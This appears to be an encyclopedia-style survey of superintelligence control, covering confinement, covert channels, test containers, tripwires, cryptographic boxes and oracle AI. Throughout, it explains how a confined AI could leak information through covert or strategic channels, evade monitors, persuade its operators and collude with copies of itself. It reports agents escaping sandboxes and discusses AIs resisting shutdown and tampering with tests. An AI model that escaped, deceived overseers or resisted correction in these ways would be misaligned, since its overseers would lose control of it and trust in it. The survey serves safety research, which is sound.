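# Controlling superintelligent AI: confinement, safety engineering and AI-completeness arguments

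## What controlling a superintelligence means and where the proposals began

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Nobody has built one, but since the 1980s computer scientists, philosophers and a few science fiction writers have asked how people could keep such a machine from doing harm. Some would seal it off from the world or limit what it may say. Others would build it so that it has no reason to do harm. A number of writers have concluded that no such method can work.

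The modern discussion usually starts from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), takes this as the basic argument for an "intelligence explosion". In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he answers his critics and defines superintelligence as intelligence far above human levels. A superintelligence must also be broadly capable, so a chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else does not qualify. The definition does not require consciousness, a body or any particular goal.

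Controlling a superintelligence means being able to keep it from doing harm, and to correct it or switch it off when people decide to. Engineers already have methods for making software reliable, but more of the same would not be enough, because test results are weaker evidence of how a superintelligence will behave. Faulty elevator software can't recognize an inspection and behave well only until it ends, so a thousand clean test runs are good evidence about the next one. A system more capable than its builders may foresee the test, the monitor and the off switch, and may work against them if they obstruct its goals.

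The instructions people give a superintelligent machine can lead it to aim at something they would want to stop. In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2012) imagined builders who order such a machine to make all people happy. Killing everyone would satisfy the order, since no unhappy people would remain. Surgery that fixes a smile on every face or a daily cocktail of drugs might satisfy it too. Yampolskiy attributed this to a lack of common sense, hence his "paradox" of a superintelligent machine too dumb to see what people meant. That diagnosis is doubtful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, a machine could understand what its builders meant and still pursue the goal as they wrote it.

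A machine in that position would also have reason to resist correction. Steve Omohundro, whose work Yampolskiy summarizes, used microeconomic theory to argue that intelligent machines will tend to preserve their goals, acquire resources and protect themselves. Bostrom uses the term instrumental convergence for the general pattern that some intermediate aims help with nearly any final one. A machine set to prove a theorem cannot prove it after being switched off, so it would have reason to resist being switched off even without malice. The strength of this tendency depends on to what extent the machine plans ahead and pursues a fixed goal, which the definition of superintelligence leaves open.

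Computer security deals with opponents who adapt. One of its older problems is confinement, which Butler Lampson posed in 1973 as the problem of stopping a program from leaking the data its user gives it. But the attacker there is another person, so defenders can hope to think of whatever the attacker thinks of. They can't hope to do this against a superintelligence, because it is by definition smarter than they are.

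### Drexler, Vinge and Chalmers

In 1986 Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his ideas on nanotechnology, proposed that people confine machines with more than human ability, study their outputs and use the results safely. The proposal is attractive because checking an answer is often far easier than finding it, and people can do the checking without giving the machine more freedom. Chemists, for example, can test a proposed medicine without giving its designer access to a laboratory.

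Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, replied in a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He described Drexler's scheme as Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution" (quoted in the forum post *satchlj's shortform*) and argued that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". In his thought experiment, a prisoner is locked in a house with only limited data access to the jailers outside, who think a million times more slowly. Vinge wrote that over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to release.

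Vinge's prisoner thinks a million times faster than the jailers, so a year of the prisoner's thought lasts about half a minute for them, and ten years last a little over five minutes. The prisoner is otherwise an ordinary human mind. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and kept "strong superhumanity" for minds that differ from ours in more than speed, about which he thought it hard to say anything precise. If the weak kind can escape, the strong kind presumably can too. Stronger walls would not prevent the escape, because the jailers free the prisoner themselves by acting on advice that looks useful.

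The same difference in speed can also help the jailers. If they take ten seconds to answer each message, the prisoner waits nearly four months for every reply and gets through only about thirty exchanges in those ten years. It has plenty of time to reason but very little information to work with. Vinge's case depends on pure thought being able to make up for that lack of information, which the thought experiment assumes. Jailers can also choose not to run the machine a million times faster than themselves, or accept only advice they can check. Vinge does establish, more narrowly, that a confined machine that gives advice influences the world through the people who take it, and that its builders have to count that influence among the risks.

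In 2010, Chalmers proposed a "leakproof" singularity. Builders would restrict the first AI systems to simulated worlds and watch them there until they understood how the systems tend to behave. He presented this as safer than starting with AI in physical bodies, but not as foolproof. He conceded that a perfectly leakproof world, one from which no information reaches ours, is "impossible, or at least pointless".

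No scheme can completely isolate a useful machine, because people must learn something from it for it to be of use, if only by watching. What they learn changes what they believe and then what they do, so the machine affects the outside world through them. Suppose a confined system designs a battery. The design is useful only if somebody reads it, and if they then build the battery, the machine's choices have shaped something outside the box. Partial isolation remains possible, and the practical question becomes how much information to let through, of what kind, and who should examine it first.

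Chalmers expected little from simulated worlds once a system had become superintelligent, and thought that one trying to escape would almost certainly succeed. His proposal is therefore useful at the earlier stage, when people can still learn about a system's tendencies at modest risk, but its usefulness depends on those tendencies lasting. Good behavior from a system that is still weak, or that has recognized that its world is a simulation, is limited evidence of how it will behave later.

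By 2012 Yampolskiy could describe a general consensus among researchers that nobody could maintain such confinement. These researchers were a small group reasoning from analogies, with no superintelligent machine to examine.

### Capability control and motivation selection

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced the standard classification of control methods, which divides them into two groups. Capability control limits what an AI can do. Motivation selection gives it goals under which it would not choose to do harm. Bostrom listed four methods in each group.

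| Family | Method | A plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability control | Boxing: isolate the system | A computer in a locked room, with a text screen and no network connection |
| Capability control | Incentives: make cooperation pay | The builders issue a reward, which only they can produce, for each useful answer |
| Capability control | Stunting: hold down its abilities or knowledge | The builders run it on slow hardware or leave human psychology out of its training data |
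| Capability control | Tripwires: stop it automatically at a sign of danger | A device cuts the power at any attempt to open an outside connection |
| Motivation selection | Direct specification: write out the rules or the goal | Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being |
| Motivation selection | Domesticity: give it modest ambitions | Its only goal is to answer the question at hand while changing as little else as it can |
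| Motivation selection | Indirect normativity: specify a way of finding the right goal | It is to do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster |
| Motivation selection | Augmentation: start from a mind with decent motives and make it smarter | Engineers copy a kind person's brain in software and then extend its abilities |

Capability control methods share a weakness because the builders must anticipate the actions of a machine that may plan further ahead than they can. A tripwire detects only what its designers thought to monitor, and a system that knows what is monitored can avoid triggering it. Incentives work as long as the system expects people to keep control of the reward, but once it can seize the supply, the reward gives it a reason to do so. Stunting is more reliable, because a system cannot use an ability it lacks, but every ability withheld is one the builders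 wanted the machine to have. Carried far enough, stunting produces a system that is no longer superintelligent.

Motivation selection would avoid these problems, since a machine that does not aim at harm would not need to be confined. But it is hard to get the goal right and to know that one has. An order to make people happy is a direct specification, and it fails because it leaves out nearly everything its writers care about. Domesticity aims for a machine that changes little. The usual example is an oracle AI, which only answers questions, but someone still has to define "changing little" for a machine whose every answer has consequences. Indirect normativity leaves the problem of stating human values to the machine, as in AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", the source of the example in the table. The builders must still state the procedure correctly, and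 they may be unable to tell whether the result is what humanity would have wanted or a mistake. Augmentation starts with motives that people have some experience of judging, but nobody knows whether those motives would survive the enhancement.

Bostrom and others therefore treat capability control as a supplement. It is most useful for limiting the damage a system can do while its builders find out what its goals are. If the builders could verify those goals directly, they would hardly need to confine the system. Because they cannot, they rely on watching its behavior in confinement, where it has the most reason to behave well.

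Some proposals don't fit neatly into this scheme. Stuart Armstrong, in work that Yampolskiy reviewed in 2012, suggested supervising a superintelligence through a chain of progressively weaker AI systems, each judging the trustworthiness of the one above it, down to a link that people can understand. Armstrong recognized that meaning could get lost between links and that a weaker system may be no better than people at judging a stronger one. If that happened, he would shut down every AI in the chain and start again, which assumes that the shutdown still works.

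Yampolskiy's survey also covered plans to keep superintelligence from being built, whereas Bostrom's eight methods are for people who have already decided to build it. Anthony Berglas wanted laws against producing more powerful processors, to deprive AI of computing power. Bill Joy called for giving up research on superintelligence, with a verification regime modeled on the one for biological weapons.

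### Yampolskiy's synthesis

Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, did more than most to turn these scattered suggestions into an academic subject, and he later argued that nobody can control a superintelligence. His 2015 book *Artificial Superintelligence: A Futuristic Approach* brought together three lines of his research: confinement, "AI safety engineering" and AI-completeness, the theory of problems that only a machine of human-level intelligence could solve. AI-completeness is relevant to judging when a machine is capable enough to need special precautions, and confinement is a way to hold that machine while people study it. Safety engineering is meant to supply methods for building and testing the machine, so that people can use evidence to decide whether to trust it or let it out.

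### Why the question is now practical

For most of this history the machines were imaginary, and Good's loop of machines designing better machines was a conjecture. AI companies now report how much of this design work their models do. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report (Soni, 2026), gives the earlier figure as 1% in March and adds that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work measured.

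An outside assessment supports this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its researchers credited much of the gain to AI itself. Outsiders can check only part of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

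Capability control has meanwhile become routine. Soni reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. The company screens every action before an agent carries it out, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000. None of these agents is a superintelligence, but isolation has already failed against systems of this general kind. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the sandboxes (isolated computing environments) that held them during training, then carried out cyberattacks.

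## Isolating the system: confinement rules and test containers

### Lampson's confinement problem

The vocabulary of AI confinement comes from a short note on shared computers, *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which describes three parties: a customer, a program called the service, and the service's owner. The customer gives the service confidential data that it needs to do its job but that its owner must not see. For example, when a company runs an outside firm's tax program on its own accounts, the program has to read the accounts, but the firm that wrote it must not learn what they contain.

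Access controls don't solve this problem, because they stop a program from opening files without permission, and here the customer has given permission. The service can still harm the customer in two ways. It might work badly, but then the customer has the wrong results as evidence and can ask for compensation. Or it might leak the customer's data to the service's owner, usually without the customer noticing. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. He wanted a method that could confine any program. A confined program might stop working, or trigger a trap if it tried to escape, as long as it could not leak data.

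Lampson sorted the ways a confined service could leak information into three kinds of channel. A storage channel is any place where the service can write and an outsider can read, such as a shared file. A legitimate channel is a route the service needs for its work, such as the bill it sends. A covert channel is one that was never meant to carry information. His example was the load a program puts on the machine, which another program can notice as a change in performance.

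The service's owner needs a copy of the bill to collect payment, so the customer can't close that route. But if the service calculates the amount, it can choose one that encodes some of the customer's data. If a bill can be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024, it can carry up to ten bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A thousand such bills could carry 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters of ordinary text. Lampson thought that restricting the form of the bill could cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. Eliminating it would take stronger measures.

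Covert channels may be slow and noisy, but if the service has any effect on what an outsider can observe, there are codes from information theory that will get a message through reliably.

Lampson's rules start from a program that keeps no memory from one call to the next, since otherwise it could save the data and hand them over when its owner next ran it. He then gave four rules:

- Total isolation: the confined program calls no other program.
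- Transitivity: if it calls a program that the customer does not trust, the same confinement applies to that program.
- Masking: the customer determines everything that the confined program puts into legitimate and covert channels.
- Enforcement: the supervisor, roughly what people now call the operating system, makes the program's effect on covert channels match what the customer specified.

Total isolation would be enough to confine a program, but it is impractical because a program needs the supervisor even to read its input. Transitivity allows calls to programs that are either confined or trusted. Nobody can confine the supervisor, so the customer has to trust it. Under masking, customers decide what they owe, which sounds absurd, but Lampson answered that companies already buy this way. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer works out the amount and sends a purchase order, and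 the vendor can refuse it. The service doesn't choose the amount, so it can't hide information in the bill. Enforcement may mean slowing the program down or adding dummy activity, which can use a lot of resources. If the customer can accept some leakage, capping the capacity of the covert channels uses fewer.

Applying these rules depends on knowing what the channels are. Lampson thought there was "not likely to be any rigorous way" to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He based his three categories on the examples he could think of, and treated those as complete only for the sake of argument. Covert channels are hard to list because designers specify only the routes they intend, and anything that two programs share might turn out to be an unintended one. A system can therefore obey all four rules for every known channel and still leak through an undiscovered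 one.

### The AI Confinement Problem

In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2012), Yampolskiy applied Lampson's problem to AI and tried to make Chalmers's idea of a leakproof world precise. He defined the AI Confinement Problem as the challenge of restricting an AI to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless the "confinement authority" authorizes the exchange. He considered an AI that breaks this protocol to have escaped.

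By this definition, one unauthorized message counts as an escape, even if the AI never copies itself to another computer or gains control of anything. This standard is demanding, but it doesn't cover exchanges that the people in charge authorize when they should not. If an AI persuades its guards to connect it to the internet, the authority has approved the exchange and, read literally, the protocol has not been broken. Yampolskiy counted the manipulation of operators among the threats, but no rule about channels can prevent the people who control them from making a bad decision.

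In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy repeated Lampson's four rules word for word as "Laws of Confinement". He credited Lampson with two types of channel, legitimate and covert, and left out storage. Lampson had introduced storage but then set it aside, because he thought fairly straightforward techniques could prevent its misuse once designers had found all of it. Storage is harder to dismiss when testing an AI, because anything the AI leaves in memory or hardware could affect the next test.

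The rules are also less effective when the confined program is more capable than its designers. Lampson needed a list of channels good enough to stop a service whose tricks came from a human programmer. For a superintelligence, the list has to include channels that no person has thought of yet. Masking works for the bill because the customer can calculate the right amount independently, but nobody can calculate a superintelligence's answer to a hard question in advance. Yampolskiy's proposal to ask the machine only "safe questions", which people could settle without it, partly restores this check.

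Lampson's less demanding option, the cap on leakage, also assumes that the program won't pick the most damaging bits to leak. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) returns to the example of the bill and supposes that the service and its owner can both reason about what the other will expect. An ordinary program that leaks ten bits has no reason to choose the most damaging ten, but a program that reasons strategically may well do so. A customer's record might run to thousands of bits, while most of the possible harm lies in the answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan, which takes only one bit to leak. The service and its owner need not agree on the question beforehand if both find it obvious which fact matters most.

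A cap of one bit per bill is too loose to protect customers' diagnoses. If one customer in a hundred has a certain diagnosis, the answer to "does this customer have it?" contains on average −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99, or about 0.08 bits, of information. Over many customers, the cap therefore allows about twelve times the capacity needed to reveal every diagnosis.

Schroeder de Witt concluded that a limit on leakage supports a conclusion about harm only if the sender is not strategic, the two parties lack the common ground to settle on a harmful fact, or the remaining capacity is too small to carry even the most harmful fact. When the harm depends on many bits of the record together, an ordinary limit is often enough.

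His note is a conceptual argument with no new experiments. He supports its assumptions with studies in which language models settled on the same conventions without discussing them, and with preliminary evidence that models can hide simple messages in their text. He also observes that earlier work on AI confinement, including Yampolskiy's, considered a single agent. His argument requires a receiver who understands the signal and can act on it, and an AI whose only readers are its own researchers may have no such accomplice. It could still try to persuade the researchers, but that takes more than one bit. Copies of the same model are more worrying because they have the same training and probably much the same sense of what is obvious. A developer who uses one copy to watch another may therefore be providing the accomplice.

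Yampolskiy thought long-term, secure confinement was unlikely, but he hoped his protocol would give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. This is easier to defend than a claim of permanent safety, but the value of the delay depends on what happens during it. If the AI becomes more capable while confined, a late escape could do more damage than an early one, which might have served as a warning. The delay is more useful if researchers can use it to learn about the system.

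### Containers for testing

Yampolskiy wrote two papers about that use of confinement with James Babcock and Janos Kramár. Both deal with artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning an AI that performs about as well as people at most cognitive tasks. A careful team would test such a system before using it, but Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) argued in *The AGI Containment Problem* that testing may itself be unsafe. Instrumental convergence gives the AI reasons to tamper with the test, copy itself elsewhere or talk its operators into something dangerous.

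A test container has to protect the test results as well as the outside world. If a contained AI falsifies the results, the researchers may conclude that it is safe and release it themselves.

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) accepts the main objection to boxing, that containment is no long-term solution, and describes it as a tool for developing systems with more durable safety properties. These include value learning, in which an AI learns what people value and acts on it, and corrigibility, in which an AI helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist them. An AI with both properties would not need a container. But experience with software suggests that developers will not get either right on the first try, so they need a contained place to make mistakes.

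Babcock's slides for a talk on *The AGI Containment Problem* list seven properties that a container should enforce.

| Property | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Only the intended code runs, and only where intended | The AI runs programs of its own, possibly outside the test area |
| No unexpected input or output channels | Information passes by a route that nobody is watching |
| Accurate logs and debugging information | Researchers judge the AI from a false record |
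| Reliable tripwires | The automatic shutdown fails when they need it |
| Reproducible execution | Researchers can't rerun a strange result to find its cause |
| Secure reset | Changes made during one test survive into the next |
| Test isolation | Tests affect one another, which makes their results hard to interpret |

Only the second property is confinement in Lampson's sense. The others mostly protect the test. The paper therefore treats an air gap, which physically disconnects a computer from every outside network, as insufficient. An air gap makes it harder for an AI to reach the internet, but it doesn't stop the AI from altering its tests, its monitors or the hardware it runs on.

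In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues sorted the existing tools into five groups. Besides air gaps, they listed programming languages that prevent a program from introducing new code and operating system features that switch off functions a program does not need. They also listed virtual machines, which divide one computer into several that are meant to be separate, and instruction-level emulators, which imitate the processor step by step and are much slower. They recommended combining tools from different groups, so that one flaw would not open the whole container, and advised against writing a new sandbox from scratch.

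They did not think these tools were ready. Every major virtualization and sandboxing product they checked had had a critical vulnerability in the previous two years, and the rate of new discoveries suggested that many more remained. They thought people could probably find and fix all the flaws that are easy enough for people to find, but saw no reason to believe the result would contain a system smarter than its designers. The record of vulnerabilities is good evidence that the software of the time had many flaws, but weaker evidence about future software, because developers can repair flaws once they are discovered.

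The hardware that AI runs on makes containment harder still. Large systems run on clusters of connected machines, while most sandboxes were designed for a single machine. Large systems also depend on graphics processors, whose driver software requires deep access to the hardware and runs close to the contained program. Babcock's slides quote a former Nvidia developer who put the hardware layers of such a driver at one to two million lines of code, plus about another million for each programming interface.

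A more recent proposal would isolate AI at a lower level of the system, using a hypervisor, the software that creates and controls virtual machines. When the cryptographer Bruce Schneier discussed this idea in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, one reader doubted that it would be effective except in the very short term. The reader cited Gus Simmons, a pioneer in the study of hidden messages, who showed that people can build a covert channel into any channel with redundancy, meaning more capacity than its message needs. Nearly all useful communication has some redundancy, so better software for separating programs cannot solve Lampson's problem by itself.

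### Tripwires and hidden information

The 2017 containment guidelines by Babcock and colleagues divide tripwires into technical ones, which monitor how a program runs, and semantic ones, which monitor what it is thinking or planning. A technical tripwire might stop an AI that has modified its own code, while a semantic one might stop an AI that is forming a plan to deceive its developers. Babcock and colleagues thought it was too early to design semantic tripwires because nobody knew what algorithms a future AGI would use.

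Language models have since made a version of it possible, because many of them write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. Schroeder de Witt's review of that research found substantial security benefits, but also weaknesses when a model disguises its reasoning or reasons where the monitor can't see. People are another weakness, because developers might ignore or disable a tripwire that seems to give false alarms, as Babcock and colleagues warned.

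The guidelines also recommended withholding some information from the AI. An AI trying to escape would benefit from details about its researchers and hardware, or from books on psychology, negotiation and computer security. Babcock and colleagues thought secrecy more promising here than in ordinary computer security, because researchers control everything the AI learns from. Ordinary attackers can look elsewhere, so hiding information from them is usually a poor defense.

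The large language models built since then don't fit that assumption well. They learn from enormous collections of text on nearly every subject, including psychology, negotiation and computer security. Developers can still withhold the details of a particular container, but the models already have much of the general knowledge. The paper had noted a related conflict with value learning. An AI can't learn what people want without information about people, and the same information would help it manipulate them.

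How much an AI could do with very little information is also disputed. The guidelines cite Yudkowsky's speculation that a superintelligence could work out a great deal about the world from a tiny amount of data. They contrast this with the view of Dileep George, a cofounder of the AI company Vicarious, that knowledge takes a long period of gradual observation. Vinge's prisoner raises the same issue, since he has years to think and almost nothing to look at. Withholding information achieves little if Yudkowsky is right, but is a useful defense even against a very capable system if George is right.

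### How much security researchers will accept

A strong container can go unused because it makes research too slow or awkward. Babcock and colleagues worried especially about containers that are usable until a researcher hits a limitation and disables an important protection to get past it. They described three levels of containment, based on how much inconvenience developers would accept.

Light containment, such as firewalls, virtual machines and ordinary sandboxes, adds almost no overhead. It suits teams that do not believe they have an AGI yet. Medium containment adds noticeable but bearable overhead. A team might keep the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs, buy specialized hardware, or add a separate layer of live supervision and test it with drills. Heavy containment is for cases that require strong theoretical reasons for confidence. Examples are a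 data center in a very inaccessible place, a machine that may answer only a few yes-or-no questions, and a program that runs entirely in encrypted form.

Earlier work had concentrated on heavy containment, which makes sense if one assumes the AI is already superintelligent. Babcock and colleagues thought that developers in a race would not use it, because whoever did would fall behind. Developers are more likely to adopt a measure that keeps costs within the same order of magnitude. For the same reason, Babcock predicted in slides that experiments would run on networked computers, with routers that limit where messages can come from and go to. An air gap would be safer but would make it hard for developers to do their work.

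This scheme assumes that developers know roughly how capable their system is. Light containment only has to hold an AI until its developers notice that they have made a breakthrough. An AI that hides its abilities, or gains them quickly, could become able to escape before anyone decides on stronger containment. Developers could reduce this risk by moving up a level early, but competition discourages them from doing so.

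The paper used this as a reason to begin early. Secure systems need time and repeated review by independent experts, since anyone can design a lock that they cannot pick themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a similar argument, citing covert channels as a security problem that researchers studied successfully decades in advance.

### Running the program in encrypted form

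Encryption can avoid some of the difficulty of listing channels. With fully homomorphic encryption, a computer can work on encrypted data it cannot read. *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* (Gentry, 2010) describes a scheme in which a worker without the secret key can carry out even very complex calculations. The result is also encrypted, and only the holder of the key can read it. For example, a hospital could send encrypted records to an outside company for analysis without revealing anything about the patients.

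In a 2012 paper, Yampolskiy suggested a limited use of this idea. An AI would have its important modules only in encrypted form, so that it could run them but not study them to analyze its own design. One early reader asked why he would not encrypt the whole program, and argued that the other measures would add little if the encryption worked and was proven secure.

Paul Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, had already worked out such a scheme. A program is itself a kind of data, so an interpreter can run one that is encrypted. The steps are these:

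1. The researchers encrypt the AI and everything it needs to know, keep the secret key well away, and let it run for a set time.
2. The AI writes its answer in encrypted form, and the researchers delete the AI.
3. A checking program, also running under encryption, examines the answer and produces one bit, yes or no.
4. The researchers decrypt that bit. If it is no, they never see the answer.

Christiano gave the example of asking a dangerous AI to design a safe one. If the design passes the check, the researchers run the new AI under encryption and decrypt only its output.

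The guarantee is proved by contradiction. If the encrypted AI could change something in the outside world in a way that a computer could detect, an observer could tell its encrypted run from that of a harmless program. But secure encryption means nobody without the key can tell the two apart in any reasonable amount of computing time. So unless the encryption is broken, the AI has no detectable effect until somebody decrypts something. Heat, radio noise and other side effects of computing, including ones nobody has thought of, reveal nothing useful, so Lampson's list no longer has to be complete for the machines that run the AI.

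Christiano noted that computations involving the cryptographic key could give off traces that a sufficiently powerful AI might recover. The security guarantee also depends on assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard for computers, which might be false.

The reader's objection to Yampolskiy is a good one, though the two proposals protect against different things. Yampolskiy placed the AI outside the encryption, where it uses modules it can't read. But an encrypted module's output is also encrypted, so the AI can't use it until something with the key decrypts it. A program that anyone can run and nobody can understand requires a different technique, called obfuscation. Christiano placed the AI inside the encryption, where it may be able to study and change its own code quite freely but can't reach the world. That arrangement is more useful for confinement, since an AI with no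 way to act through its hardware is less dangerous even if it understands itself perfectly.

Even full encryption doesn't make a dangerous answer safe, because somebody eventually decrypts and reads it. Christiano regarded checking the answer as the weak point of his scheme. A commenter on his post thought people were very unlikely to learn how to verify a finished AI supplied by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a safe one themselves. The scheme is more convincing for problems with one correct answer that a computer can verify. If several answers would pass, the AI can influence people by choosing among them.

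Encryption also hides the AI from its researchers. Reading its logs and watching what it does are among the main reasons for building a test container, and encryption prevents both. Researchers could run a tripwire under encryption and decrypt only its alarm, but they would have to decide beforehand what should trigger it. Whole-program encryption could replace many of the barriers in a container, but not the parts that let people learn from a test.

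The other obstacle is inefficiency. In 2010 Christiano called the known schemes "very inefficient" and expected them to improve over years or decades. Schneier, in *Homomorphic Encryption Breakthrough*, welcomed the discovery but warned readers to separate theory from practice. Babcock's slides and the 2017 guidelines treated encryption as one of the expensive options.

Encrypted computing has become faster since then, but it still requires far more computation than ordinary computing, a serious drawback for AI models that already fill large data centers. At a thousandfold slowdown, a one-day test would take nearly three years. Christiano speculated that the overhead might eventually fall to a tenfold slowdown on 20 times as many processors. That is still 200 times the computation, well beyond what Babcock and colleagues thought a competitive developer would accept.

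Work on the idea has nonetheless continued. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, a plan from December 2023, relies on schemes that run only on quantum computers, but their security does not depend on unproved mathematical assumptions. A commenter questioned whether a formal proof was worth pursuing for its own sake if it showed only that a superintelligence can run only encrypted code and cannot communicate. Other forum posts argued against cryptographic boxes in August 2024 and offered a solution in July 2026.

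### Isolation in 2026

AI companies now isolate systems that do real work as well as systems under test. A system under test may need only a few inputs and a place to put its answers, but an agent doing research has to write code, run experiments and use other software, so its container has to leave wider channels open for it to do its work.

Anthropic's screening of its agents' actions resembles Lampson's trusted supervisor in that a program outside the agent decides what gets through. An outsider can't tell from the small share of actions blocked how many harmful ones got through or how many of the blocked ones were harmless. The company can afford to screen every action, so the method fits the description of medium containment, with a cost that a competitive developer will bear.

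OpenAI's 2026 sandbox failure is direct evidence about light containment. The 2017 guidelines expressed doubt that light containment would hold a superintelligence, but hope that it would help with less powerful systems. The agents that escaped OpenAI's sandbox were among those less powerful systems.

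## Restricting what the system may answer

Even a container without leaks has to let answers out, so some researchers have tried to restrict the answers. They propose building an AI that only answers questions, and the stricter proposals also limit what people may ask and how the AI may reply.

### Oracle AI

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined such a system, called an oracle AI, in detail. Armstrong made the case more briefly in a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. He contrasted oracles with "genies", which try to carry out their owners' wishes, and with AIs that act on goals of their own. For example, an engineer might ask an oracle how to strengthen a bridge and then decide what to do, whereas a genie would strengthen the bridge itself.

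Armstrong thought an oracle was safer partly because people communicate with it only by text. It has no limbs or factory, so it can't build anything, which removes many physical ways of escaping.

Armstrong also thought that libertarians, communists and religious groups, who would each want to give a free-acting AI different values, could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers questions accurately. That description is also much shorter than a description of human values. He concluded that a safe free-acting AI is many orders of magnitude harder to build than a safe oracle, though he cautioned against taking the estimate too literally.

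The short description is harder to put into practice than it looks. Armstrong noted that a rule about staying in the box has to allow waste heat out but forbid a laser beam, and has to cover modified copies of the oracle as well as the original. Accuracy is also a weak requirement when a question has several true answers. Armstrong conceded that giving an oracle a goal that provably prevents harm would be nearly as hard as giving one to a free-acting AI, and that anyone who managed it could probably build the free-acting version too. An oracle's advantage is therefore greatest when its builders have not fully worked out how to give an AI a safe goal.

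An oracle can still do harm through the people who read its answers. Armstrong worried most about persuasion, which people have tried to study with role-play games. An oracle could also supply a valuable technology with a hidden flaw, or become so important to the economy that nobody dares to switch it off. Such dependence can develop even if the oracle isn't hostile. If a country runs its hospitals and power grid on an oracle's advice, switching it off will disrupt them even after people begin to doubt the advice. Even an honest oracle can give dangerous knowledge to an owner who means to misuse it.

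The goal of answering questions may itself cause trouble. If the builders reward an oracle for the number of questions it answers correctly, it has a reason to slant its answers to get more computing power and easier questions, since both would help it score well. Yudkowsky argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that a powerful optimizer without human values is frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions".

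### Armstrong's precautions

Armstrong would begin with a physical box, and he preferred crude barriers to sophisticated ones. An oracle might defeat an advanced electronic lock, but it can't break down a wall without a body. He would then restrict the oracle's answers. An oracle that can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" gives out at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits per answer. One that can state a probability to three digits gives out about ten bits. Narrow answers slow down any attempt at persuasion, but people have to ask more questions to learn the same amount, which gives the oracle more opportunities to persuade them.

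Resetting the oracle after each run would prevent some long-term plans. Armstrong expected limiting the information it receives to help less, because people can't tell how much a superintelligence could infer from the wording of a question.

He was more hopeful about checking answers at random. If people ask only questions they could eventually solve themselves, they can pick a thousand answers and work each one out in full. They must choose which answers to check after the oracle has given them, since an oracle that could predict the checks would lie only in the answers that won't be checked. If it lies in 1% of its answers, the chance that a thousand checks all miss the lies is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If it lies in one answer in a thousand, the chance rises to 37%. If it tells a single lie in a million answers, a thousand checks will miss it 99.9% of the time. Random checking therefore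 gives good evidence of an oracle's general accuracy but protects poorly against a single well-placed lie.

Another precaution is to ask several oracles the same question without letting them communicate. A lie would then work only if they all told the same one, which is unlikely if their designs and goals differ. Copies of one model would be a much weaker check. Armstrong also considered tempting the oracle by placing forbidden resources within its reach. He thought such traps would be useful early in development but nearly useless against a superintelligence, which would recognize them.

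Changing the oracle's motives would be more effective than any of these measures, but no one knows how to do it. Training with human feedback can teach an AI ideas that its builders can't define, but Armstrong warned that it also teaches the AI which responses please people, and so gives it practice in manipulation. A builder could instead make the oracle care very little about the future, so that it has less reason to plan ahead. Or the builder could adjust its goal to make it indifferent to how its answers affect people, so that it would gain nothing by misleading them.

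Armstrong found the results "generally discouraging", since physical barriers were not enough and the other methods were insufficient, problematic or even dangerous. He still recommended directing research toward oracles, because many precautions work only on an AI in a box.

### Safe questions

Yampolskiy's 2012 paper on confinement considered several levels of communication, from unrestricted conversation to none at all, and chose one in between. Under his proposal, people would ask the AI only safe questions:

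1. They write the question together with every answer the AI may give.
2. They make sure that, as far as they know, each answer is about equally likely to be right.
3. They confirm that people could find the right answer without the AI, given enough time.
4. A group of experts reviews the question.
5. The AI picks one of the answers and outputs nothing else.

In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox specified that the reviewers should be trained AI safety engineers who know the AI's design and its container. They also loosened the third condition to require only that people be able to verify an answer, which allows more questions.

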